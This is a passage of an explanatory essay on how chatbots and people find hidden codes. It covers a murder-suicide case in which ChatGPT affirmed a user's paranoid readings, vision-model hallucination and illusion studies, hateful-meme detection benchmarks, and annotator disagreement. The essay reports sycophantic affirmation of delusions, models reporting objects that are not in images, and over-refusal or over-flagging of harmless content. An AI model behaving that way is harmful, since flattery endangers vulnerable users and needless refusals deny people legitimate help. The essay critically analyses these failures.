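A user's belief that a code exists can also lead a model to find one. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. It differs from the effect of a leading question, because a convinced user can still ask a neutral question. Zangari and Marcuzzo suspect that sycophancy explains some of the imaginary puns, since other researchers have found that training on human preferences can make models too agreeable. They did not test this, and their prompts did not come from users who insisted that a pun was there. The influence of a user's belief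 is clearer in long conversations with people who are already convinced.

### Users who think a message is meant for them

In psychiatry, a "delusion of reference" is a false, fixed belief that ordinary events or objects carry a personal message. A person with such a belief may bring a chatbot material unrelated to any known code. One example is Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker with a history of mental instability, who killed his mother and himself in Connecticut in August 2025.

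The Wall Street Journal's *A Troubled Man, His Chatbot and a Murder-Suicide in Old Greenwich* (2025) reports that Soelberg uploaded a receipt for Chinese food and asked ChatGPT to scan it for hidden messages. Before analyzing the receipt, the chatbot answered "Great eye" and agreed that it needed "a full forensic-textual glyph analysis". It then claimed to find references to his mother, his ex-girlfriend, intelligence agencies and an ancient demonic symbol. A restaurant has no reason to print messages about a customer's mother, so the base rate for such a code is practically zero.

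The Journal's account draws on police reports, interviews and nearly 23 hours of videos in which Soelberg scrolled through his conversations. Its reporters did not have the full chat log. Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025) report in *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* that a lawsuit by his mother's estate makes further allegations, including that ChatGPT told him the names on soda cans were threats from an "adversary circle" and that OpenAI had instructed the model not to challenge false premises. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking but did not address the merits.

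The conversations do not show that ChatGPT caused the killings. Soelberg's troubles went back years, and the publicly available chats contain no specific discussion of killing his mother or himself. ChatGPT also suggested contacting emergency services when he said he had been poisoned. One case also doesn't show how often chatbots affirm such beliefs. OpenAI has since replaced the model with GPT-5, which it designed partly to reduce sycophancy.

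Even so, the published exchanges show how a model can make an imaginary code harder to disprove. Soelberg suspected that a printer he shared with his mother was spying on him. ChatGPT told him to disconnect it, move it to another room and record how she reacted. If she got angry, it said, she was protecting something, "whether complicit or unaware". But most people would be annoyed if someone unplugged their printer and took it away, so her anger would not be evidence that she was spying. And because she could be "unaware", even a sincere denial would fit the theory.

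Deniability caused a similar problem when Soelberg became suspicious of the new packaging on a bottle of vodka and asked ChatGPT to tell him if he was crazy. ChatGPT assured him that he was not and said that the bottle fitted a "covert, plausible-deniability style kill attempt". People use dog whistles because they look innocent, but most things that look innocent are innocent. A model that treats an ordinary appearance as a sign of concealment can therefore find a hidden threat in anything that looks ordinary.

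Long conversations can make this worse, because the model's earlier claims become part of the material it reads. Soelberg appears to have used ChatGPT's memory feature, which carries details from one chat to another. A symbol "found" on a receipt could then seem to support the next suspicion, although both came from a frightened man's exchanges with an agreeable chatbot. At one point he asked ChatGPT for a clinical profile because he wanted an objective third party's opinion, and it put his risk of delusion at "near zero".

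## Symbols, gestures and memes in images

A photograph contains many more possible clues than a sentence does. Someone looking for a hidden message in a picture of a man at a barbecue can examine his hands, his tattoos, his shirt, the number on the house behind him and the flag next door. A chance match becomes more likely with each detail they examine. A picture can also change what words mean. "Love the way you smell today" is normally a compliment, but it becomes an insult when it appears over a photograph of a skunk. A model also has to see a picture correctly before it can interpret it, so a mistake about a shape can lead to a false accusation.

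*M-QUEST* (De Giorgis, Chen and Ilievski, 2026) lists ten elements that contribute to understanding a meme. They include its words, its objects and their arrangement, background knowledge, the maker's intent, and the use of a caption placed on an object to show what the object stands for. A small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, extracted these elements from 1,000 memes and wrote a question and answer about each meme's toxicity. Human judges accepted both the question and the answer for only 307 memes.

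### Seeing what is not in the picture

Seeing faces in clouds, coffee stains and burnt toast is called pareidolia. *Seeing Faces in Things* (Hamilton, Stent and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a visual type of apophenia and presents 5,000 photographs of objects that people see as faces. A leading face detector missed most of these faces, but its score roughly doubled after further training on animal faces.

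Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026), in *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, used the same photographs to test whether a model that reports a human face is really responding to the face. They asked six small, older models to classify each face as human, animal, cartoon, alien or other. They then asked again after cutting the face into tiles and shuffling them, and after replacing it with a patch of its average colour. The table shows how often two of the models answered "human" for 400 faces that people had read as something else:

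| | Original | Shuffled | Flat colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59% | 25% | 0% |
| Qwen2-VL | 51% | 59% | 100% |

The models' results were similar on the original pictures, but only LLaVA's answers depended on the face. When asked only to describe flat patches, Qwen2-VL described a person in all 20 it was shown. The wording of the categories also affected the answers. The classification figures above come from a prompt that explained "human" as "a human face". When the prompt gave only the category names, Qwen2-VL called none of the flat patches human.

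The same test would work for symbols. If a model reports a Nazi symbol in a tattoo and still reports it after someone has scrambled the tattoo, it must be reacting to something else, such as the man's shaved head or the wording of the question.

*MIRAGE* (2026) gives examples of larger models answering questions about images that nobody had supplied. Gemini 3 Pro invented a Texas licence plate, including the number, and three models identified the same missing object differently, as Saturn, Mars and the Moon. The answers began with phrases such as "Based on the image provided". A user whose upload had failed could therefore receive a confident interpretation of an invented number.

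### Mistaking look-alikes for illusions

A model may also see a picture reasonably well but mistake it for a famous one. *The Illusion-Illusion* (Ullman, 2024) tested this with ten well-known visual illusions, including one in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal. For each illusion, Ullman made a look-alike without the trick. In the arrowhead look-alike, one line really was much longer, and in another, an ordinary duck replaced the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit. Nine of the ten illusions also had plain controls to check that the models could answer the basic question.

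The three leading models of the time, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini, treated most of the look-alikes as illusions. When the prompt began "In the following visual illusion", they treated all or nearly all of the look-alikes that way. They also mistook some of the plain control images for illusions, which Ullman had not expected. The test was small, with one look-alike per illusion, and the models are now old.

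Later tests found similar errors in newer models. In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) altered 27 classic illusions by different amounts so that the well-known answer became wrong. GPT-5 was right about 91.7% of the originals but only 4.5% of the altered versions. On matching pictures without the parts that cause the illusion, the alterations lowered its accuracy less, from 96.6% to 52.2%. Some of the drop on the illusions therefore happened because the changes were hard to see, but the rest suggests that GPT-5 was recalling the famous answer.

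When Sun and colleagues instructed GPT-5 to ignore prior knowledge and compare the shapes carefully, its accuracy on illusions of size rose by 64 points for the altered pictures but fell by 84 points for the originals. The instruction seems mostly to have replaced one default answer with another. A prompt that warns a model against seeing hate symbols everywhere could likewise make it miss real ones, so developers need to test such a prompt on both real hate symbols and harmless lookalikes.

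The most recent retest, Watanabe's *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (2026), had more encouraging results. It tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 on 300 new drawings of 25 illusions and their controls. Some controls contained a real 10% difference, for example in the length of two lines. Sonnet noticed the difference at least 99% of the time, as did Haiku when allowed to think before answering. Without thinking, Haiku noticed it 77% of the time.

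The models still answered some questions from memory. One control resembled the Kanizsa triangle, in which three notched discs create the impression of an undrawn triangle. Watanabe turned the notches outwards, which removes the impression, but the models reported a triangle in 90–100% of their answers. They also reported motion in static patterns that lacked the feature that creates the illusion of motion. In a check before the main experiment, summaries of the models' reasoning included the illusion's name and typical answer before the models gave their own answers.

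The wording of the question had a large effect too. When Watanabe asked factual questions, such as which line was actually longer, the models gave the answer suggested by the illusion at most 13% of the time. When the question was how the picture looked, they gave that answer 71–89% of the time, even after the prompt had stated the truth. That is a reasonable answer to a question about appearance, since people continue to see an illusion after learning how it works. But it means that a yes to "Does this look like a Nazi salute?" is weak evidence that the gesture is one.

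Ordinary photographs are harder than line drawings. Zhao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) collected 650 confusing photographs and wrote more than 3,000 questions about them for *Can LVLMs Uncover the Truth Behind Visual Illusions?* Without extended reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 61.4% correctly and GPT-5.5 answered 59.2%. They did somewhat better, at 68% and 69%, on photographs in which an object happens to resemble something familiar. A model faces the same situation when a window frame or a drain cover happens to resemble an extremist emblem.

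### Puns made of pictures and words

Some memes have a hidden meaning that comes only from combining the picture and the caption. Puns can test whether models connect the two. In *I See What You Did There*, Xu, Sheng and colleagues (2026) created 445 illustrated puns, such as two pears holding hands above the words "We make a great pear", and two imitations of each. One imitation replaced the key word with a plain description of what was happening. The other replaced the object with an unrelated one, so that two apples might hold hands above "We make a great apple".

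The researchers tested 11 models. In one task the models only had to say whether each item was a pun, and in another they also had to explain the two meanings. These are the results for puns based on sound:

| | Puns accepted, yes or no only | Imitations accepted, yes or no only | Puns accepted, with explanation | Imitations accepted, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 93% | 62% | 79% | 9% |
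| GPT-4o | 93% | 67% | 84% | 21% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98% | 73% | 97% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 87% | 97% | 65% |

A plain yes from GPT-5.1 had a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, because the model also accepted most of the imitations. Requiring an explanation raised the ratio to almost 9, but GPT-5.1 then missed more real puns. The same requirement raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio only from 1.1 to 1.5, so its yes remained weak evidence.

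Xu and colleagues found four kinds of invention in the false explanations:

- Words: the model replaced the word in the caption with the one that usually completes the phrase, reading "fan" where the caption had "lamp".
- Sounds: it claimed that two very different words sounded alike, such as "banana" and "soul".
- Meanings: it gave a word a sense that it does not have, for example by treating "banana" as if it meant "pair".
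- Objects: it reported something that was not in the picture. After reading the word "date", one model saw the fruit of that name where the picture showed an apple.

The invented objects are the most worrying for anyone checking a photograph for symbols, because the model's interpretation of the picture changed what it reported seeing. A caption about white pride could similarly lead a model to report a hate symbol in a blurred tattoo. It might then cite the tattoo as evidence that the caption is racist, although the caption was its only reason for seeing the symbol.

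The stronger models made fewer of these errors with a more structured prompt, which required them to describe the picture literally, copy the key words exactly from the caption and only then look for a real link in sound or meaning. With this prompt, the share of imitation sound-based puns that Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly rejected rose from 35% to 50%, and it still recognised 95% of the real ones. However, one old open model went from calling almost nothing a pun to calling almost everything a pun.

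### What benign confounders test

The Hateful Memes dataset, which Facebook released in 2020, uses a similar matched control. It contains 10,000 memes, some of which are hateful only because of how the picture and text combine. For many of these, the dataset includes a "benign confounder", a version made harmless by changing either the picture or the text. The skunk meme, for example, becomes harmless if a rose garden replaces the skunk. *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (Selvanayagam and Kurti, 2025) illustrates the idea with a caption about having a "blast". The caption suggests an explosion and a racist stereotype when the picture shows a man in traditional dress, but only a good time when it shows friends dancing at a party.

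A detector that uses only the caption must classify both versions the same way, so it will be wrong about one. Benign confounders therefore test whether a model combines the picture and the text, but not whether it can interpret secret codes, since many of the hateful memes rely on stereotypes that most adults would recognise.

Selvanayagam and Kurti gave GPT-4o mini about 500 of these memes. It flagged 113 of the 125 hateful ones, but also 104 of the 362 harmless ones, so only 52% of its flags were correct. These figures seem to include 144 memes that the model refused to discuss. The paper says they are excluded, but the figures add up to 487, the total with refusals, and an appendix says the researchers counted each refusal as a "hateful" verdict. If so, about two thirds of the 217 flags were refusals, and the results measure the model's judgement less well than they seem to.

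To find out what had caused the refusals, the researchers sent the 144 pictures again without their captions. GPT-4o mini refused half of them and discussed the other half. The researchers concluded that the model has separate filters for pictures and text, each of which ignores context. This does not follow for the pictures that the model discussed, because the combination of picture and caption could have caused the original refusals. Sending the captions alone would have helped settle the question.

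The pictures that the model refused on their own included a photograph of Hitler, but also a laughing Leonardo DiCaprio, a Pride parade and a group of Ethiopian Jews. A user who asks whether such a picture is hateful may take a refusal as a yes, although the model has given no verdict.

Some of the other supposed errors are debatable. GPT-4o mini flagged a meme that put the words "bank took your house?" on a picture of a Native American, because it interpreted the meme as a reference to the historical displacement of Native Americans. The researchers say the model invented this connection, but many people would probably make it too.

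Chowdhury, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found clearer examples of both kinds of error in older models. LLaVA and Claude 3 Haiku flagged a harmless meme, apparently because it contained the word "Jewish". Claude 3 Haiku also approved a meme that put the words "family trip in Mexico" on a picture of a distressed immigrant family with a border agent, and described it as a meme about a family holiday.

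### When the surrounding post does not help

Models can get worse at detecting hateful memes when they also see the accompanying social media post, even though the post is in the author's own words and should help to show what the author meant. In *Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?*, Xing, Chai and colleagues (2026) asked eight models whether each meme in M3, a collection of 2,455 memes from X, Weibo and 4chan, was hateful, with and without its post. Adding the post lowered accuracy for five models, raised it for two and made no difference to one. It also made six of the eight worse at identifying the type of hate, such as racial or religious.

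Accuracy hides an important change in the errors:

| | Accuracy, meme only | Accuracy, with post | Recall, meme only | Recall, with post | Precision, meme only | Precision, with post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% | 80% | 89% | 94% | 84% |
| Gemini 3 | 67% | 73% | 42% | 60% | 93% | 86% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 87% | 86% | 83% | 87% | 92% | 87% |

When given the post, these three models found more of the hateful memes but also flagged more harmless ones. GPT-4o's false positive rate rose from about 6% to about 20%. The extra false positives lowered its accuracy only a little because more than half of the memes in M3 are hateful, but they would lower it much more on a platform where few are.

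M3 is an imperfect test of context, however. Three models drafted the labels, and the researchers automatically accepted a label when the models largely agreed. One of the three, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, was also tested on M3 and had the highest accuracy of all the models when shown only the meme. The prompt for labelling the type of hate told the models to judge the content of the image, which may be why adding the post seemed to reduce accuracy. The researchers also excluded pictures without text and memes that remained ambiguous after review, so M3 cannot measure how well models recognise a symbol that appears without words.

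A cautious model can also miss much of the real hate. On Weibo, where most posts are in Chinese, Gemini 3 found only 17% of the hateful memes with the post as context, though every meme it flagged was hateful.

### What a wrong reading costs

People misread images too, sometimes with serious consequences. In 2017, users of 4chan started a hoax claiming that the OK hand sign stood for "white power". Some white supremacists then began using it with that meaning. The man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, made the sign in court in 2019. Later that year the Anti-Defamation League, which tracks antisemitism and extremism, added the sign to its database of hate symbols, but warned that most people who use it still mean only "OK".

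In June 2020, a stranger photographed a San Diego utility worker with his hand hanging out of his company truck's window. The picture spread online, described as a white power sign, and his employer fired him. He said that he had been cracking his knuckles and did not know the sign had a racist meaning. The company said it had investigated thoroughly, but the man who posted the picture later admitted that he might have misinterpreted it.

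A moving hand can briefly form an OK sign by accident, and a photograph can capture that moment. A video would have been much better evidence. It would also have helped to know whether the worker was posing for the camera, had ever used other white supremacist symbols or had shown any interest in the movement. In Christchurch, the man making the sign was facing press cameras and had published a white supremacist manifesto, so there was little doubt about what he meant.

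The meaning of a tattoo can also be uncertain. In March 2025, the United States sent more than 200 Venezuelan men it accused of belonging to the gang Tren de Aragua to a prison in El Salvador. A government checklist that emerged in court treated eight points as enough to identify a member, and tattoos associated with the gang counted for four. One of the men was a professional footballer with a tattoo of a crown above a football. His lawyer said he had chosen it because it resembled the badge of Real Madrid, his favourite team. Officials had also cited a photograph of him making a hand gesture, which the lawyer said meant "I love you" in sign language. The Department of Homeland Security said its assessments relied on more than a single tattoo. The men spent four months in the prison before a prisoner exchange returned them to Venezuela.

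Experts on Tren de Aragua say the gang has no identifying tattoos. If they are right, the crown has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The tattoo artist's account, criminal records and contacts with known members would all be better evidence. But a tattoo can be strong evidence of membership in other gangs. Some members of MS-13 have the gang's name tattooed, and it is hard to think of an innocent reason for that.

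A 2025 decision by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, shows how context can separate innocent from extremist uses of a symbol. One of the three Instagram posts the board considered contained a kolovrat, a spoked wheel that some Slavic pagans use as a religious symbol and some neo-Nazis use as a version of the swastika. The other two contained the Odal rune, a letter from an ancient alphabet that the Nazis adopted and that many people still use for its historical or spiritual associations.

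The board agreed with Meta that the kolovrat post should be removed. The symbol appeared with the words "Slavic Army" on a picture of a woman with a partly covered face, and the caption expressed hope that her people would "wake up". The board also supported removing one of the posts with an Odal rune. The woman in it wore an Iron Cross with a swastika, and a T-shirt showing an assault rifle and the slogan "Defend Europe". Neither post was likely to have an innocent meaning, and leaving such posts up helps extremists recognise one another and recruit.

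The remaining post showed an Odal rune wrapped around a sword, with a quotation from the German writer Ernst Jünger, and offered prints for sale. Its history of the rune left out the Nazis' use of it, which could be a reason for suspicion, but nothing else clearly promoted Nazi ideology. The board agreed with Meta that the post should stay up. It also asked Meta to explain publicly how it decides which symbols to ban, and to watch for signs that a ban is removing large numbers of innocent posts. A detector that only matched the rune would have classified both posts containing it the same way.

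## When annotators disagree

Researchers check whether a detector is calibrated by comparing its probabilities with the right answers. For coded posts, the "right answer" is nearly always a label from human readers, called annotators, who often disagree.

Suppose ten annotators read a post and six call it coded. A detector that gives the post a probability of 60% has matched the share of people who would call it coded, as far as ten votes can show. But the probability might be meant to estimate the chance that most people would call the post coded, which is about 73% if every possible share was equally likely before the vote. Or it might be meant to estimate the chance that the author intended the hidden meaning, which can't be determined from the vote. Someone who sees only the number can't tell which of the three it estimates.

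### Why people disagree

Several people might read the post "The cosmopolitans have ruined this city" differently. One calls it innocent because she has never heard that "cosmopolitan" can be code for Jews. Another knows the code but can't tell whether this writer is using it, and wants to see the rest of the account. Two more agree that the writer was probably repeating a phrase without knowing its history, but one calls the post a dog whistle because he accepts Saul's definition, and the other follows Witten and says it isn't one. A reader who has often been the target of such remarks finds the post hostile, while a reader who hasn't sees only a complaint about snobs.

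Annotators may differ in their knowledge of the code, the context they have, their definitions, and their values or experience. A glossary would help those who don't know the code, and the writer's other posts would help those who lack context. A written rule would make annotators with different definitions give the same answer, even if none of them changed their minds. It is less clear that anything could, or should, remove a difference in experience.

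Carelessness also contributes to disagreement. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on disagreement, cites a finding that annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. So some of the disagreement between two people would also appear if one person did the work twice.

The sources of disagreement can be hard to separate. *Latent Hatred* (ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, 2021) classes the tweet "Horrors... Disney will be forced into hiring Americans" as implicit hate because, coming from a particular hate group, it implied that Disney was refusing to hire white people. An annotator who calls the tweet harmless may not know about the group, or may know and still think that a joke about hiring isn't hate speech.

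### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of posts to which two annotators give the same label, but this can be misleading when codes are rare. Here are invented results for 100 posts:

| | Ben says coded | Ben says innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Ana says coded | 5 | 5 |
| Ana says innocent | 5 | 85 |

Ana and Ben agree on 90 posts, mostly because they both call nearly everything innocent. Each of them flags 10% of the posts. If they chose those posts at random, they would both flag 1% and both pass 81%, and so agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa measures how far they get beyond chance:

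kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha extend the idea to more than two annotators, and their values mean much the same thing.

Reported kappa values for annotator agreement on coded and hateful language vary widely. The two trained annotators who labelled Firoozfar and colleagues' 2,000 posts reached 0.852 on whether a post contained coded language. In *ParsHate* (2026), a collection of Persian tweets, kappa was 0.69 for whether a tweet was hateful but 0.51 for whether the hate was implicit. ElSherief and colleagues' trained annotators, who sorted implicit hate into types such as irony and threats, reached 0.61 on one batch and 0.55 on a later one.

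The gap is probably mainly due to the annotators being asked different questions. Firoozfar and colleagues asked only whether a post hid a meaning, and two people can easily agree that a disguised spelling such as "coc@!ne" does, even if they disagree about whether it harms anyone. Annotators of implicit hate have to find an unstated meaning and then decide whether it is hateful.

Kappa also depends on how common coded posts are. In Firoozfar and colleagues' dataset, 44.8% of posts were coded, so their kappa corresponds to the annotators agreeing on about 93% of posts. If annotators agreed equally often on a collection where each of them flagged 10% of posts as coded, kappa would be only about 0.6.

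Training explains less than one might expect. Firoozfar and colleagues' annotators practised on 150 posts, but the *ParsHate* team also ran a pilot with 250 tweets, and ElSherief and colleagues gave their annotators seven practice batches. Detailed guidelines, however, can greatly improve agreement. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) describes an experiment in which three groups labelled the same 200 Twitter posts. The group with detailed guidelines on hate speech reached a kappa of 0.78. The group with only a short definition reached 0.15, no better than the group whose members gave their personal feelings.

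The guidelines led annotators to apply the same rule, which is useful if the rule is good but doesn't necessarily make their labels more accurate. A high kappa also doesn't show that annotators recognised the codes, because two people who have never heard of a code will both label a post containing it as innocent.

### Crowds, experts and targeted groups

ElSherief and colleagues collected tweets from American hate groups and their followers, removed those with openly hateful words, and had three crowdworkers label each remaining tweet as explicit hate, implicit hate or not hateful. At least two of the three agreed on 95.3% of the tweets. Three people picking labels at random, in the proportions of the final dataset, would reach a majority about 95% of the time, because there is no majority only when all three choose different labels.

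All three workers agreed on 45.6% of the tweets, compared with about 35% for workers picking labels at random. The comparison is rough, because individual workers probably used the rarer labels more often than the final dataset suggests. Still, a majority vote among three workers is weak evidence that a tweet is implicitly hateful.

Three trained research assistants reviewed the 4,909 tweets that the crowd had labelled as implicit hate and rejected 756 of them (15%) as not hateful. Most tweets had only one reader at this stage, so another assistant might have rejected different tweets.

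Annotators' beliefs also influence their labels. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and answer questions about their views. Five of the posts were anti-Black without being vulgar, such as "I don't get government benefits just for being white". People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated these posts as less racist, with a correlation of −0.57, so the scale accounted for about a third of the variation in ratings. The correlation with conservative politics was −0.44. Annotators' race mattered less. Black annotators rated the posts as slightly more offensive than white annotators did (3.85 against 3.59 out of 5), but the two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they found them.

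The strongest of these correlations arises partly because the scale and the posts overlap. The scale measures, among other things, whether people deny that racial inequality exists, and one of the five posts says that racism against Black people "isn't that big of a deal". Someone who agrees with a post is unlikely to call it racist. The same problem arises in practice, because a platform that recruits annotators without asking about their views will get some who agree with the posts they are judging. A second study, in which 173 people rated 571 posts, also linked racist beliefs to lower ratings of anti-Black posts.

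Annotators' verdicts can depend on whether they belong to the group a post is about. Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) studied this in *ModelCitizens* for eight groups, including Jews, Muslims and women. Three members of the group and three outsiders rated how toxic each post would be to that group. The two sets of annotators reached different verdicts on 27.5% of the posts. Outsiders more often saw harm where members of the group did not, particularly in posts about women, Jews, and Black and LGBTQ+ people. For posts about Asians, outsiders more often missed harm that Asian annotators saw.

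Group membership can't explain all of that 27.5%, because panels of three people often disagree by chance. If 60% of people would call a post toxic, two randomly chosen panels of three will reach opposite majorities about 46% of the time. Statistical tests did find real differences between members and outsiders, though the differences were weak for posts about Latinos and Mexicans. The posts also came from a collection of machine-written hate and contained few real codes that outsiders might not know.

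Suvarna and colleagues then had GPT-4o write a conversation around each post to see how context affected the ratings. With that context, members and outsiders agreed more often about posts on Asian and Black people but less often about posts on the other six groups. Extra context can give people new things to disagree about, especially if it leaves the writer's intention unclear.

Experts also disagree, often about the same texts as everyone else. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared subject experts, careful non-experts, crowdworkers and language models on texts from political science. Where the language models agreed with one another, the experts agreed 93% of the time. Where the models disagreed, the experts agreed substantially less often. Running several models is therefore a cheap way to find hard cases, but it won't find a code that none of the models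 can detect, because they will all label the post innocent.

Experts can also disagree because they use different criteria. *Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately Targeting Language in Online Discourse* (2025) examined comments on which one expert had dissented. In some cases, the experts could agree that the comment targeted a group but not that the targeting was inappropriate.

### Reclaimed slurs

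Reclaimed slurs are an unusually clear case where the label depends on the speaker. Gender-queer annotators labeled an earlier dataset, described in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024), so that they could decide what was harmful to their own community. This works best if members of the community broadly agree.

Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, found that members of the same community often disagreed when labelling posts that contained a slur against their group. They collected 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs, which they call the n-word, the f-word and the b-word. The 21 annotators came from the Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities, and each labelled posts with a slur against their own group. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.21 for the b-word. The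 annotators were all recruited through networks for AI researchers, so they were probably more alike in education and work than their communities are. But they received no training, which may have lowered agreement.

Chance and colleagues also asked annotators whether each post should be reported as hate speech, first if its author belonged to the community and then if the author did not. For some posts, the answer changed. But specifying the author's membership did not make annotators agree much more with each other. Alpha was 0.18 for authors inside the community and 0.15 for those outside. In interviews, annotators attributed their readings to their own past experiences with the word.

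*Policy Over Purpose*, the November 2026 audit, tested eight language models and Perspective API on the same 300 posts. It reduced the annotators' answers to a single majority label, either reclaimed or derogatory. Across all three slurs, the systems' kappa with that label ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. A system that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right about 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model did better, and only when the prompt defined the two kinds of use. WildGuard, a model built to screen requests to chatbots, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful.

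The labels partly explain these low scores. The systems scored highest on the b-word and lowest on the n-word, and agreement among the annotators followed the same order. When annotators barely agree, replacing a few of them could change the majority label, so even an excellent model would match it poorly. The annotators also assumed that the author belonged to the community, which the models' basic prompt apparently did not mention. But noise alone should produce a kappa near zero, and nearly every system scored below zero on the n-word, which suggests a real tendency to treat reclaimed uses as hateful.

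Telling a model that reclaimed language is allowed is only a partial remedy. When the auditors added such a statement to the policy given to Google's ShieldGemma, its F-score rose from 45% to 64%. But its estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 13 points for reclaimed posts and 6 points for derogatory ones, so the model improved largely because it became more lenient towards both kinds of post.

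### Leaving out the disputed posts

Researchers often remove posts on which annotators disagree because those posts have no agreed right answer. This makes the test easier than the detector's actual task. If 800 of 1,000 posts are clear and 200 are disputed, a detector that matches the majority label on 95% of the clear posts and 60% of the disputed ones has an accuracy of 88%. Removing the disputed posts raises that to 95%. If the detector is always 95% confident, it will also look perfectly calibrated in the reduced test. People tend to ask about posts they are unsure of, so disputed posts may be more common among their questions. If half of the questions are about disputed posts, the detector's accuracy will be 77.5%.

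*Agreeing to Disagree* (2021) measured this effect for offensive language. Its classifiers' F-scores fell sharply as agreement among the annotators decreased, and the best score on the most disputed posts was 57.4%. The classifiers did better on these posts when trained on posts with high or moderate agreement than when trained on disputed ones.

There can be good reasons to leave out disputed cases. Halevy, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Antisemitic Incident Classification*, used reports an activist organisation had collected from American campuses. They kept only types of incident that two rival definitions of antisemitism both cover, and dropped reports whose only labels concerned hostility to Israel. This let them test whether models recognise antisemitism without first settling a political argument. But a good score on the remaining 4,410 reports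 can't show how a model would handle disputed incidents.

### Keeping the disagreement

A soft label records the distribution of annotators' judgements instead of a single verdict. If six of ten annotators call a post coded, its soft label is 60% coded and 40% innocent, whereas its majority label is "coded". A model trained on soft labels can learn to predict the whole distribution.

Muscato, Bushipaka and colleagues (2025), in *Embracing Diversity*, compared the two methods on identifying the writer's position in articles about controversial topics. With majority labels, their better model was right 56.1% of the time and had an average confidence of 57.3%. With soft labels, its accuracy rose to 60.4% and its confidence fell to 48.8%. The test had only 139 articles, so the gain in accuracy amounts to six articles. With soft labels, the model is underconfident by the usual standard, but its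 lower confidence may correctly reflect people's disagreement about the articles.

Other researchers try to predict how each annotator will label a text. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola et al., 2025) describes a competition, Learning With Disagreements, that included both this task and estimating the share of annotators who choose each label. The competition had no hate speech data that year, so its closest material to a dog whistle was a set of online replies that might be ironic. The best system's estimate of the share of people who would call a reply ironic was off by 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for a baseline that always gave the most common answer. When predicting individual annotators' labels, the best system was wrong 28.9% of the time and the baseline 31.6%.

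These improvements are small, and every annotator in the test had also appeared in the training data, whereas a public chatbot would have to predict the judgement of strangers. Examples of an annotator's earlier labels helped the winning system a great deal, while facts such as age and gender made almost no difference.

Models of individual annotators, which are meant to protect minority opinions, are worst at predicting the people who hold them. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 methods on 46 datasets and found larger errors for annotators who often disagreed with others. Having fewer labels from someone did not significantly increase the error. The difficulty therefore seems to come from the unusual opinions themselves, and collecting more labels from the same people may not solve it.

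### Calibration to a majority

Suppose a detector predicts exactly what share of people would call a post coded. It gives a probability of 60% to each of 100 posts that 60% of people would call coded. If the majority label counts as the truth, all 100 posts are coded. The detector is right every time but only 60% confident, so it appears badly underconfident. To look calibrated, it would have to give every post 100%, which would hide the 40% of people who disagree.

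Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) demonstrated the problem with real votes in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*. They used pairs of sentences for which 100 people had judged whether one sentence followed from the other. A perfect predictor of those votes had an average gap of 25 points between its confidence and its accuracy. An ordinary language model had a gap of 14 points, so the usual measure ranked it above the perfect predictor. The perfect predictor's gap was so large partly because the collection consisted of pairs on which earlier annotators had disagreed.

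Baan and colleagues also tried a standard correction that makes all of a model's probabilities less extreme. It reduced the model's calibration gap from 14 points to 3, but the average distance between its probabilities and the human votes fell only from 26 points to 22. The model was now well calibrated to the majority, but its probabilities were not much better at showing which sentences divided people. They conclude that researchers should compare a model's probabilities directly with the distribution of votes for each item.

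Calibration to a majority is meaningful if the question is how most people would vote. If 60% of people would call a post hateful, a detector that can predict the vote with certainty should answer 100%, and an answer of 60% is a mistake. It is misleading to test a detector on that question and then present its answer as the probability that a post is coded, or as the share of people who would find it hateful.

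Comparing a model's probabilities with annotators' votes also requires many votes per post. If 60% of people would call a post coded, the share who do so in a panel of three will typically be off by about 28 points, and in a panel of 100 by about 5. Most hate speech datasets have closer to three annotators per post.

### Disagreement that comes from ignorance

Annotators' votes are a sensible target if the question is how people read a sentence, but a poor one if some annotators lack a relevant fact. Suppose two of ten annotators know a new neo-Nazi code and call a post coded, while the other eight have never seen the code and call the post innocent. The soft label is 20%. If all ten then read a reliable explanation of the code and nine now call the post coded, the original 20% mostly measured how well known the code was. Soft labels from the general public would therefore be lowest for the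 best-hidden codes.

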